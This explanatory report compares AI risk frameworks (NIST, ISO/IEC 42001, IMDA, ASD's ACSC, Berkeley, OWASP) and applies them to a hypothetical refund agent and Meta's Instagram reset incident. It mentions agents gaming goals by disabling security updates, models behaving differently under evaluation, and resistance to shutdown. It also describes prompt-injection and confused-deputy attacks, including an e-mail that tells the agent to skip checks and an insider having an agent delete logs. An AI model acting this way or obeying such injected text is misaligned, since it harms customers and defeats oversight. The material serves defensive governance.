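# Governing misuse, autonomy and integrity risks in deployed generative and agentic AI

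## The three kinds of risk and what a risk management framework is

Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content for people to use. An agent is software in which an AI model plans and takes actions through tools over several steps, such as searching a database, sending a message or making a payment. An agentic system has one or more agents. Organisations now run both generative and agentic systems, and three things can go wrong with either. People may deliberately use the system to cause harm or break rules. The system may do something wrong or unauthorised even though nobody intended harm. The material it reads, the content it produces or the records of its actions may stop being trustworthy.

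A risk management framework is a published set of steps, roles and controls for finding, rating, reducing and monitoring misuse, autonomy and integrity risks. The two basic roles are the developer, which builds the model or system, and the deployer, which puts it to use and is responsible for that use. One firm can be both, for instance when it builds its own agent around a model rented from a supplier.

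### From producing content to taking action

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) with its American, Canadian, New Zealand and British counterparts, distinguishes generative AI from agentic AI. Generative AI makes content that a person then reads or acts on, whereas an agent connects to other software and takes the action itself.

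A hypothetical retailer, with invented figures, uses an AI agent to read customers' e-mails, look up their orders and issue refunds. The agent issues 10,000 refunds a month averaging 40 euros, or 400,000 euros in total. For 200 of those refunds, it also changes the bank details because the customer asks for the money in a different account. A purely generative system would only draft a reply, and an employee would decide whether to pay.

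Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no settled definition of an agent, but it lists an agent's parts. Simple chatbots have three of these parts too. The model, usually a large language model, interprets the customer's e-mail. The instructions set out the agent's role and limits in ordinary language, and include rules such as the retailer's refund policy. Memory holds information from earlier exchanges or other sources, so a customer who wrote last week doesn't have to start again.

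Planning and tools turn this into an agent. In planning, the model produces a series of steps for the task: find the order, check the delivery date, compare it with the policy, pay. Tools connect the model to other systems, and the retailer's agent has tools for the order database, payments and customers' bank details. (IMDA also counts protocols, the standard formats agents use to exchange messages with tools and each other.) The remaining parts are controls and logs. Controls limit what the agent can do and include access restrictions, guardrails that check for unsafe instructions or policy violations, and human approvals. Logs record the agent's actions and decisions so that somebody can reconstruct them later.

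Mistakes can occur in each of these parts. A model can invent an order number, a plan can drift from what the customer asked for, and even with a correct plan, the agent can call the right tool with the wrong amount. The refund agent's errors reach somebody's bank account, whereas a chatbot's errors appear on a screen, where a person has a chance to catch them.

### Action-space and autonomy

Much of an agent's risk depends on two properties that are easily confused, its action-space and its autonomy. The action-space is the set of actions the agent can take, which is limited by its tools and its permissions on those tools. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides how to reach a goal without human involvement. It depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and how often a person must give approval before the agent acts.

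IMDA illustrates the difference with a single software engineering agent in four settings:

| | Less autonomy | More autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller action-space** | Lists the files in a directory, but needs approval to read any particular file; cannot write files or reach the web | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write files or reach external systems |
| **Larger action-space** | Browses the web, reads and changes files, but only with approval at each step or by a fixed procedure | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases features and fixes on its own |

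The agent at top right works alone and can do very little damage. The agent at bottom left could do a great deal of damage, but only with a person's consent or by following a procedure that somebody wrote in advance. An organisation can change an agent's autonomy without changing the damage it can do, and vice versa, so it isn't enough to ask how autonomous an agent is.

The retailer has the same choice. It could shrink the agent's action-space by removing the tool that changes bank details, while still letting the agent issue refunds unaided. This would follow the rule of least privilege, which gives a system only the access its task requires. Or it could keep the tool and add a checkpoint, a step where an action waits for human approval. An employee would then confirm each of the 200 changes, which would reduce the agent's autonomy without changing its action-space.

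Withholding a tool is more reliable than requiring approval, because approval depends on the reviewer's attention, which can lapse late in a long shift. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it, is one of the reasons IMDA gives for doubting that people can oversee agents continuously. One employee can properly examine two hundred approval requests a month, or perhaps ten per working day, but not ten thousand.

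### Misuse, autonomy risk and integrity failure

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system, by its users or by outsiders, to cause harm or break rules. In an everyday form of misuse, customers push a shop's assistant out of its role to get a general-purpose AI for free. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* reports that users did this with Amazon's Rufus. One common technique is prompt injection, which is placing text in a model's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions.

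Autonomy risk is the risk that a system takes actions that are wrong, unauthorised or outside its task, without anyone intending harm. For example, an AI assistant shopping on someone's behalf might buy something they did not want. TechRadar's *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* describes how customers can then end up in a dispute with their bank over the money.

An integrity failure occurs when a system's inputs, outputs or records of its actions become untrustworthy. Customer service chatbots that make up company policies are a familiar example, and they have led to confusion and even lawsuits, according to *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026).

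"Integrity" has two established senses. In computer security, *information security*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names integrity, confidentiality and availability as the aims of the field. NIST's entry for *integrity* collects more than twenty definitions from official publications, most of which mean that nobody has altered or destroyed the data without authority.

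The other sense concerns content. In the generative AI volume of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), "information integrity" describes information that people can trust. Such information is accurate, separates fact from opinion and inference, states any uncertainty, and can be traced to its original source through a clear chain of custody.

Either property can fail without the other. Suppose the refund agent writes "customer returned the goods" in the log when no parcel came back. The entry is false, but if nobody tampers with it, it still has integrity in the security sense. Now suppose an employee with no right to edit the log corrects the entry. The entry is now accurate, but unauthorised people can rewrite the log. A refund agent needs both properties, so "integrity failure" here covers the loss of either.

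Other bodies group the risks differently. NIST suggests one possible grouping into technical malfunction, misuse by humans and wider effects on society. It places information integrity under misuse, while noting that some risks cut across the groups. IMDA sorts risks by outcome: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. The division into misuse, autonomy and integrity is useful in practice because the remedies differ. Barring a dishonest customer does not prevent the agent from making honest mistakes, and solving either problem does not make an unreliable log reliable.

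But a single event can belong to all three. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical company that gives an agent broad write access across the file system so that it can install software patches. An insider asks the agent to apply a security patch on all machines and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The event involves misuse by the insider, autonomy risk because the agent's permissions let it delete logs as well as install patches, and integrity risk because the evidence is lost.

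### Password resets for strangers

A similar failure affected Instagram in the spring of 2026. Its owner, Meta, ran an AI-assisted support tool that could e-mail password reset links to people locked out of their accounts. Meta reported in its *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general that the system did not properly check that the e-mail address in the request matched the one on the account, so a stranger who supplied their own address received the link. According to Meta, the stranger could then log in unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

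Meta reported 20,225 hacked accounts in a filing with Maine's attorney general, and Maine's listing dates the start of the attacks to about 17 April, according to *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026). Meta discovered the flaw on 31 May, more than six weeks later. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* cites a *New York Times* figure of about 34,000 affected users, which is compatible with Meta's count because it includes roughly 20,000 compromised accounts.

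Attackers clearly misused Meta's AI support system. They disguised their location to match the account owner's region, and some went after short usernames that sell for high prices on underground markets, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026).

The autonomy risk came from the tool's power to change e-mail addresses and reset passwords, actions that ordinary users could not trigger directly, as The Decoder pointed out in *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*. Security specialists call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged system to act for them. Strictly, autonomy risk is about harm that nobody intends. These attackers intended harm, but the same flaw could also have caused it by accident. On Meta's description,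 an honest user who mistyped a new address would also have sent the reset link to a stranger.

Integrity failed at several points. The system treated an unverified address as the account owner's. Intruders then published posts under other people's names. Meta also could not determine from its records who had accessed each account. Its figure of 20,225 accounts is an upper bound because the rightful owners may have accessed some of them, as SecurityWeek noted in *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*. Nor could Meta tell what personal information, if any, the intruders had viewed.

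Meta maintains that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate piece of code. If so, the episode is weak evidence that language models misbehave but much better evidence about how they are deployed. IMDA counts controls among the parts of an agent, so on that view a missing identity check is a defect in the agent, whichever team wrote the code, and the harm to the owner of a hijacked account is the same in either case.

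### Risk, controls and what remains

NIST and IMDA define risk in nearly the same way, as a combination of how likely an event is and how severe its consequences would be. In IMDA's list of risk factors, the scope of an agent's actions affects the impact of a failure, while its level of autonomy affects the likelihood, since an agent that chooses its own steps is harder to predict. Access to external systems affects both, because attackers can enter through the connection and the agent's errors can spread through it.

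A control is any technical or organisational measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. The retailer can make wrongful refunds less likely by requiring the agent to find a matching return in the warehouse records before it pays. A cap on the size of a refund limits the loss from an error but does not make the error less likely. Staff training and contract clauses are also controls.

Controls rarely bring a risk to zero. Suppose one refund in a hundred goes to someone with no right to it. With 10,000 refunds a month averaging 40 euros, that is 100 wrongful refunds and a loss of 4,000 euros. If the warehouse check stops three quarters of them, 25 get through and the monthly loss falls to 1,000 euros. The risk that remains after controls are in place is called residual risk, and someone must accept or refuse it. A named manager might well accept losing 1,000 euros a month as a cost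 of business. A much rarer event is that a fraudster changes bank details to redirect refunds. The manager might refuse that risk, even though 200 average refunds a month total only 8,000 euros, because the victims are customers and the money may be impossible to recover.

This is why organisations sort uses and actions into risk tiers. Those in the same tier get the same controls because their risk is rated alike. Looking up an order, paying 40 euros and changing a bank account can belong to different tiers, even if one agent does all three.

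All these numbers are less certain than they look. NIST warns that some generative AI risks are still unknown and that others are hard to estimate, partly because the science of measuring AI systems is immature. The retailer will not know whether its agent's error rate is really one in a hundred until it has tested the agent and monitored it in use.

For that reason most frameworks describe a cycle of identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring risks, though they name the stages differently. The retailer *identifies* that a fraudster could redirect a refund. It *assesses* how likely this is and what it would cost. It then *treats* the risk, for example by adding controls or by giving up the use. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to keep agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which, read strictly, would remove the refund agent's access to bank details. IMDA observes that ordinary software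 with fixed rules serves some tasks better than an agent. Finally, the retailer *monitors* what happens and returns to the earlier stages if it finds an anomaly.

Meta went through this cycle quickly once it found the flaw. It disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links the same day, then began reviewing similar recovery procedures on its other platforms. The earlier failure was in monitoring, because for six weeks each wrongful reset had looked like a customer getting help.

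## What the main frameworks require

The main frameworks share the cycle of identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring risks, but each covers only part of it in detail. Some explain how to run the cycle, including who decides, what to record and when to review. Others catalogue risks, or list attacks and the technical controls against them. An organisation that adopts only one framework will therefore have a gap, and choosing well depends mostly on knowing where each framework's gap is.

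None of these frameworks is binding in itself, but that can make little difference in practice because NIST's frameworks often influence purchasing rules and regulators' expectations, as the law firm Pillsbury points out. AI developers also have their own safety frameworks, but these cover the precautions a developer commits to take with its models, not how a retailer should run a refund agent.

### NIST's framework and its generative AI profile

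NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is the most general of these frameworks and applies to any AI system. It divides the work into four functions. Under *govern*, the organisation sets policies, assigns responsibilities and keeps an inventory of its systems. Under *map*, it establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under *measure*, it tests and tracks those risks. Under *manage*, it decides whether to go ahead, treats the worst risks first and plans for switching the system off if necessary.

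Each function is divided into numbered outcomes, 72 in all, which describe a result and let the organisation choose the method. One outcome under *manage*, for example, is that the organisation has a way to disengage a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and someone responsible for doing so. NIST also lets the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. If the retailer decides to accept 1,000 euros of wrongful refunds a month, it should document that tolerance, but the framework doesn't determine whether the figure is too high.

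A profile applies the general framework to one technology or sector. NIST published its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) in July 2024. It covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, and lists more than 200 suggested actions under the framework's four functions.

Several of the twelve risks concern misuse. They include easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the production of violent or hateful content, and the production of abusive sexual content. Information security is another, because generative AI can help attackers and can itself be attacked, for example through prompt injection.

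Three other NIST risk categories relate to integrity. Confabulation is NIST's term for false content that a model presents confidently. Information integrity concerns whether people can trust and trace content. Value chain and component integration covers third-party data, models and software whose origin or quality the deployer can't easily check.

The profile is weaker on autonomy. Its closest entry, human-AI configuration, covers how people and systems work together, including automation bias. NIST wrote the profile mainly with content in mind, so it offers the retailer plenty of material on false statements in customer e-mails but very little on which permissions a payment tool should have.

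### Where NIST's work stands in late 2026

NIST is revising version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, according to the framework's web page. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a further profile on critical infrastructure. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

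Of those three, misinformation matters most for integrity. The Generative AI Profile's entry on information integrity deals partly with false and misleading content, so a revision that follows the same instruction could reduce the US guidance on it. There is no obvious reason to change the guidance on integrity in the security sense, which means protection against unauthorised changes. Version 1.0 is still the text to work from, but an organisation that relies on its expectations about misinformation would do well to copy them into its own policy.

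The terminology in newer US documents is also changing. An executive order directs US agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page revised on 30 September 2026, still lists the risk management framework as the AI Risk Management Framework.

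Much of NIST's work on AI agents is unfinished. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 to support industry-led standards and open protocols. Pillsbury expected the work to cover security controls, agents' identities and permissions, interoperability, and testing. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a concept paper about agent identity by 2 April. These consultations do not yet give deployers any requirements to comply with.

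The planned control overlays would be more immediately useful. NIST's Special Publication (SP) 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls selected from such a catalogue and adapted to a particular use, with guidance. NIST plans five overlays, for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers.

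NIST published the concept paper for its AI control overlays in August 2025 (Collins, 2025, *NIST Issues Special Publication for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*). After an update in January 2026, the publications list of NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) contained a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning but no overlay. A later project page, which uses the new SI vocabulary, still refers readers to the concept paper for draft descriptions. Deployers looking for an official American control set for agents therefore seem to have to assemble their own.

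NIST's most recent publications deal with incidents and attacks. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It contains ten voluntary practices, primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies add that the practices may also apply to deployers.

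In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting where more than 400 participants discussed incidents caused by attacks, misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to adapt its general incident-response guide and may include a separate part for harm that involves no cyberattack. A week after the workshop report, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems, open for comment until 18 December. The taxonomy will give security teams common terms for attacks, but not instructions for configuring the retailer's agent.

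### The ISO/IEC standards

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and regular reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI work. To meet the standard, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess its AI risks, assess the effects of its systems on people and society, decide how to treat the risks, audit itself and have senior management review the results.

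An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, covering matters such as data quality, event logs and the responsible use of AI systems. An organisation can leave some out but must justify its choice in a statement of applicability. Outside auditors can certify conformity with the standard, which is a large part of its commercial appeal.

ISO/IEC 23894, also published in 2023, provides guidance on managing AI risk, but organizations cannot be certified against it. It adapts ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, by adding objectives and sources of risk specific to AI. It lists the level of automation as one of these sources but does not address agents more directly.

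The two standards are easy to use together. A retailer could use 23894 to decide how to assess the refund agent, and 42001 to make sure that the assessment happens, that someone acts on it and that management reviews it again the next year. Neither standard specifies whether the agent should be able to change a customer's bank details.

### Frameworks written for agents

Singapore's framework is the easiest starting point for a deployer. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them or buy them, and it has four dimensions, which the organisation works through repeatedly:

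1. Assess the risks and set bounds on them before building or deploying the agent.
2. Make people meaningfully accountable for what it does.
3. Put technical controls, testing and monitoring in place.
4. Give users the information and training they need to use it responsibly.

Version 1.5 added system complexity and reliance on third-party products as risk factors, along with risks that arise when several agents interact. IMDA prefers limits that don't depend on the model's cooperation. It is better to block a tool through access controls than to instruct the agent not to use it. (GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has a companion framework based on agents' capabilities.)

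*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is more of a security manual. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and divide the risks of agents into five classes. Privilege risks come from excessive access or stolen identities. Design and configuration risks come from choices such as checking an agent's permissions only at start-up. Behaviour risks include shortcuts that meet a goal's wording but defeat its purpose. For example, an agent told to keep a system running might disable security updates to avoid restarts.

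Structural risks arise because an error can spread through the connections between agents, tools and outside components. Accountability risks arise when nobody can trace an action to the component that caused it. The agencies recommend practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and say whether each stage's practices are mainly for developers, vendors or operators. They want organisations to manage these risks within their existing cyber security arrangements instead of creating a separate discipline for AI.

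The *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (February 2026), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, keeps NIST's four functions and extends them to agents. It addresses problems such as unintended goals, agents that acquire extra privileges, and resistance to shutdown. Because current tests can miss dangerous behaviour, it recommends containment and several layers of defence for capable agents. An organisation that already uses NIST's framework can add the profile without reorganising its documentation, and for now the profile partly fills the gap left by NIST's own work on agents.

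OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes the narrowest document, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Its ten entries are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory or context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. A development team can check its work against the list in an afternoon and find risks it has overlooked, but the list doesn't cover who may accept the risk that remains.

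### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | Addressee | Status in late 2026 | Misuse | Autonomy | Integrity | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI RMF 1.0 | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Voluntary; under revision | Test security and resilience | Define human oversight; keep a way to switch off | Show that the system is valid, reliable and transparent | Controls specific to agents |
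| NIST, Generative AI Profile | Developers and deployers of generative AI | Voluntary; dates from 2024 | Address weapons information, abusive content and cyberattacks | Guard against over-reliance | Address confabulation, traceability of content and third-party parts | Permissions on tools |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | In force since 2023; certifiable | Define intended and responsible use | Assess effects on people | Control data quality; keep event logs | Technical limits for agents |
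| ISO/IEC 23894 | The same | Guidance since 2023 | Include security among the objectives | Treat automation as a source of risk | Treat poor data as a source of risk | Detailed controls |
| IMDA, version 1.5 | Deployers of agents, built or bought | Voluntary; regularly updated | Model threats; apply least privilege | Limit tools and procedures; require approval at significant steps | Trace untrusted data; log actions | A cut-off for acceptable risk |
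| ASD's ACSC and partners | Government, critical infrastructure, industry | Advice, published 2026 | Verify identity and permission at every request | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Validate inputs and outputs; deny agents write access to logs | A definition of "low-risk" |
| Berkeley profile | Developers and deployers of agents | Voluntary; February 2026 | Assess malicious use | Match oversight to autonomy; plan for shutdown | Monitor and trace actions | A route to certification |
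| OWASP Top 10 | Teams that build and secure agents | 2026 edition | Prevent goal hijacking, tool misuse and abuse of privileges | Contain cascading failures and rogue agents | Protect memory and messages between agents | Who accepts the remaining risk |

None of the eight frameworks sets an amount of money, an error rate or a number of incidents above which an organisation must stop. Each organisation has to set its own limit, so two firms can follow the same framework faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same agent.

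### One fraudulent refund under two frameworks

Suppose a customer of the retailer falsely claims in an email that she has sent back a pair of shoes. She also includes an instruction for the agent to skip the warehouse check and pay the refund into a new account, and the agent follows it.

Under Singapore's framework, the retailer would have rated the risk of this use before building anything. Several of IMDA's factors raise the rating. Payments leave little room for error and are hard to reverse, the agent handles personal data, and it reads messages from strangers, any of which may contain an injected instruction.

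The retailer would then set limits. It could set a fixed procedure in which the agent looks up the order, checks the warehouse record and then pays. It could also have the payment system reject any refund without a matching return, regardless of the e-mail's contents, which would have stopped this fraud.

IMDA also calls for human approval before irreversible actions, such as payments. Read literally, this means 10,000 approvals a month. One employee can properly examine 200 a month, so the retailer would need fifty employees, which would defeat the purpose of using the agent. But IMDA also describes requiring approval only for payments above a set amount, and the retailer would almost certainly choose that option. It would then decide whether it could tolerate the remaining losses.

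Under the five-country guidance, the first question is whether paying refunds is a low-risk, non-sensitive task. ASD's ACSC gives no test for either term. A refund of 40 euros to the customer's original card might qualify. Changing the bank details on a customer's account is hard to describe as non-sensitive, so a careful reader would take that tool away from the agent, which would make the fraudster's new account useless.

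For the payments that remain, the agencies concentrate on access. In one of their scenarios, which is close to this case, an organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and gives broad access to a scheduling component from another supplier. An attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on permissions it checked earlier, and the attacker reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies' remedies include verifying permission at each request, issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and separating agents so that a breach of one does not expose the others. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes.

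Singapore's framework would give the retailer a rating, a spending threshold and a signed decision about residual risk. The five-country guidance would give it a shorter list of permitted tasks and a much longer list of security settings. Neither would reliably stop a customer from getting a refund by posting back a box of stones, because the warehouse would record a return and the agent would have every permission it needed to issue the refund. To prevent that, the retailer needs the same fraud checks it would apply to a human clerk.

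Even whether this was an "AI incident" depends on the definition. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. Unauthorised financial transactions are among their examples, but an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. So a significant unauthorised payment could qualify if the agent skipped the warehouse check without being told to, but not if the e-mail told it to. The definition suits a laboratory that wants to know when its models depart from their instructions, but a retailer that used it for its incident log would leave out much of its fraud.

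### Low-risk tasks only, or any task with bounded risk

The two frameworks disagree about how far an organisation should go with agents at present. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. IMDA accepts that some tasks don't suit agents, but it doesn't rule out sensitive tasks. An organisation may use agents for these if it has limited the risk and finds the remaining risk tolerable.

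The agencies base their case mainly on their view that methods for evaluating agents' security are immature. Results can shift with small changes of wording, tests only partly reproduce real conditions, and a model may even behave differently during an evaluation. An organisation that can't validate an agent can't know that its controls have made a high-risk task safe, so it makes sense to choose tasks in which a failure would do little harm. The agencies also point to gaps in security tools and to rules designed for human staff that transfer badly to software. They write partly for defence and critical infrastructure, where a mistake can do far more harm than an incorrect refund.

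IMDA considers agents useful and holds that organisations can adopt them with more confidence if they manage the risks properly. Design measures, such as a spending cap or a fixed procedure, can reduce both the likelihood and the impact of a failure. A ban by type of task doesn't account for this, because it applies equally to agents with and without such measures. IMDA also has doubts about continuous human oversight, which is another reason to prefer limits that work without a supervisor.

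At Bank of Singapore, agents read clients' tax submissions, property documents and dividend statements, then draft a memo on where the client's wealth came from. People check the work, and the agents have no authority to make decisions. IMDA presents this as a good example of bounded autonomy, but because the documents are sensitive, the bank's use would fall outside what the five-country advice recommends, even though the agents only write drafts.

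The agencies and IMDA differ less than their headline positions suggest. The agencies recommend human approval for actions such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, which implies that they expect agents to be involved in some of these actions. They also describe gradually widening agents' access and autonomy as evaluations support it, and they link their caution to the fact that standards are still immature. IMDA, for its part, warns against deploying an unmodified version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with weak default security, in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions.

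Neither side offers much evidence about results. The agencies' scenarios are hypothetical, and IMDA's cases describe what companies set up, with few figures on what went wrong afterwards. In one case, the automation company Dayos lets an agent handle password resets in its internal IT support without an engineer, because it rates them as low in severity and fully reversible. Dayos audits a sample every two weeks, and its help desk is internal. Still, Meta's experience with password resets on Instagram, a public service, shows that such a rating can be badly wrong when the reset link reaches a stranger.

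The best argument for the stricter rule is that it does less damage when an organisation misjudges its own risks. Singapore's approach is better where the organisation can limit losses through a control outside the model. That approach suits the refund agent's small payments, because the payment system can cap each refund and the monthly total, but not its changes to bank details, where a cap wouldn't protect the customer.

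### Combining a management system, a risk profile and a control list

Organisations can combine frameworks by using each for a different purpose. A management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 defines who makes decisions and how often. A risk profile, such as NIST's for generative AI or Berkeley's for agents, lists the risks to consider, and a control list provides the measures to address them.

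NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 applies the structure of its Cybersecurity Framework, which many security teams already use, to AI. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI, and it gives each cybersecurity outcome a proposed priority from 1 to 3. A company with little time could start with the outcomes given priority 1.

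The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation, has extended its existing list of controls to AI through three companion guides produced with two security companies. One guide covers language models, one covers agents and one covers the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The publishers promote the guides as a way to secure these systems without adopting a new framework, according to the press release *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides*, published by Zawya. An organisation can then use OWASP's ten entries to check whether its chosen controls miss a type of attack.

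The retailer could cover all three layers in one entry of its risk register, the document that lists its risks and what it has done about them. The risk is that the agent pays a refund because of an instruction hidden in an e-mail. NIST's profile classifies this under information security, and OWASP's list under goal hijacking. The controls are a separate, limited credential for the payment tool and the block on refunds that have no matching return. Under the management system, a named manager accepts the remaining loss, and an internal auditor later checks that the block still works.

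Combining the frameworks fails when a different department owns each layer. For example, the compliance team has a policy and the security team has a completed checklist, but neither has noticed that the agent has a new tool. A single register with one line for each risk offers some protection against this, and it means the retailer doesn't have to describe the same refund in three different sets of terms. A small firm that buys a finished agent could reasonably start with Singapore's framework and OWASP's list, and adopt ISO/IEC 42001 when its customers start asking for a certificate.

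## Assigning responsibility and keeping a register of systems

A risk register is useful only if someone is responsible for each risk in it and the organisation knows which AI systems it runs. The organisation therefore needs a separate AI register, with one entry for each system.

### Who decides what

IMDA divides the work among four groups. Leaders (the board, executives and heads of department) set the goals for using agents and decide which uses and data to allow and how problems are escalated to them. Product teams design, build, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it. Cyber security teams set baseline safeguards and regularly run test attacks on the system to find weaknesses. Users follow the policy, attend training and report faults promptly.

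The retailer's board might allow agents to pay refunds but not to grant credit, and let a manager accept up to 1,000 euros a month in wrongful refunds. Someone above the product team should set this limit, because the team would otherwise be tempted to set it at whatever loss the agent produces.

IMDA's four groups don't include a named owner who is responsible for a particular use from approval to retirement. For the refund agent, this could be the head of customer service. She needs the authority to switch the agent off, or she would be blamed for mistakes she couldn't stop. The scheme also lacks an independent risk team to challenge the people who built the agent. Cyber security staff do this for attacks, but not for errors such as giving an honest customer the wrong refund.

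Australia's National AI Centre (NAIC) also recommends appointing a senior leader with enough authority and understanding to oversee all of the organisation's AI use. According to its *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), the complexity of AI can otherwise leave gaps in which nobody takes clear responsibility.

### PwC Singapore's report-drafting agents

PwC Singapore has a named owner and a risk team for a system that drafts the research and analysis sections of internal reports. A user chooses the sections. Three agents, working mostly in sequence, then use PwC's templates, gather material from the sources and write a draft in seconds.

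In IMDA's account of the case, the use case owner confirms that the business needs the system and that the use fits PwC's wider AI rules, and remains accountable for responsible use and human oversight. The Technology Risk Management Team helps assess security and compliance risks and advises on controls over models, tools, access rights and data sources. An internal development group, the AI Factory, builds and maintains the system, monitors changes to the underlying model, and manages updates so that users don't have to. The users, who know the subject, check each draft for accuracy, completeness and method before anyone relies on it.

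The risk team only advises, and IMDA mentions no power to veto a launch. That may be enough for drafts, because an expert reads them before they are used. The retailer's refunds go out without that review, and a customer who receives too much has no reason to report it. The retailer would therefore have to assign the users' checking duty to somebody else and give its risk team more than an advisory role. IMDA gives no error rates for PwC's system, so the case is evidence that a firm can divide the work this way, but not that doing so prevents mistakes.

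### A central committee or owners in the business units

Organisations can give these decisions to a central AI committee or leave them to the business units. A committee sees every proposal, so it can notice when, for example, marketing and customer service are both building agents that read the same order database. It can also apply one standard to all proposals, and its members usually have less to gain from a quick launch. But the head of customer service knows which refund disputes are ordinary, hears the complaints first and bears the losses in her own budget.

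When business units act alone, each tends to build agents for its own tasks. SAP's *AI Agent Sprawl* (2026) describes the result as agents that don't work together and that nobody can audit consistently. Strict central control can also backfire. Max Goss, a Gartner analyst quoted by SAP, warns that companies that block agents will push employees towards unapproved tools, which he considers far riskier. SAP sells software for managing agents, and Goss is giving a professional opinion. Neither compares companies that took different approaches.

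According to IMDA, the pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels of agency based on factors such as permissions, data and the amount of human oversight. Agents at the lower levels get a quick, light review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the highest go to the company's enterprise architecture reviewers.

The retailer could copy the principle on a smaller scale. A committee would keep the register, set the rules and review any agent that moves money. The business units would own their agents and approve the harmless ones. The committee shouldn't own any agents, because if refunds start going wrong on a Sunday night, each of its nine members may expect another to act.

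### What goes in the register

NAIC's *AI register template* (2026) has twelve fields for the system's name and version, owner, status, source, purpose, intended uses, limitations and prohibited uses, foreseeable misuse, data, registration date, risk screening result and the people it affects. Several descriptions in the June 2026 edition are beside the wrong field, so anyone who copies it should check them. NAIC wants the register to include AI features inside common software packages. It also recommends having an administrator record changes, and asks staff to consult the register before they build or buy anything, in case a similar system already exists.

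The template suits a chatbot better than an agent. It has no fields for tools, permissions or the date of the last review, although a new tool or permission can change the damage an agent could do overnight. With those fields added, the refund agent's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and status | Refund agent, version 2.3; operational |
| Owner | Head of customer service, entered by name, with a named deputy |
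| Purpose | Answer refund requests sent by e-mail and pay those that meet the refund policy |
| Scale | 10,000 refunds a month, averaging 40 euros; 200 changes of bank details |
| Source | Built by the retailer's product team around a rented model |
| Model and version | Supplier's name, exact version number and date of the last change |
| Tools | Order database, warehouse records, payments, customers' bank details |
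| Data | Customers' e-mails, contact details, orders and bank details |
| Permissions | Read orders and returns; pay refunds; change bank details without approval |
| Prohibited uses | Granting credit; paying more than the customer paid |
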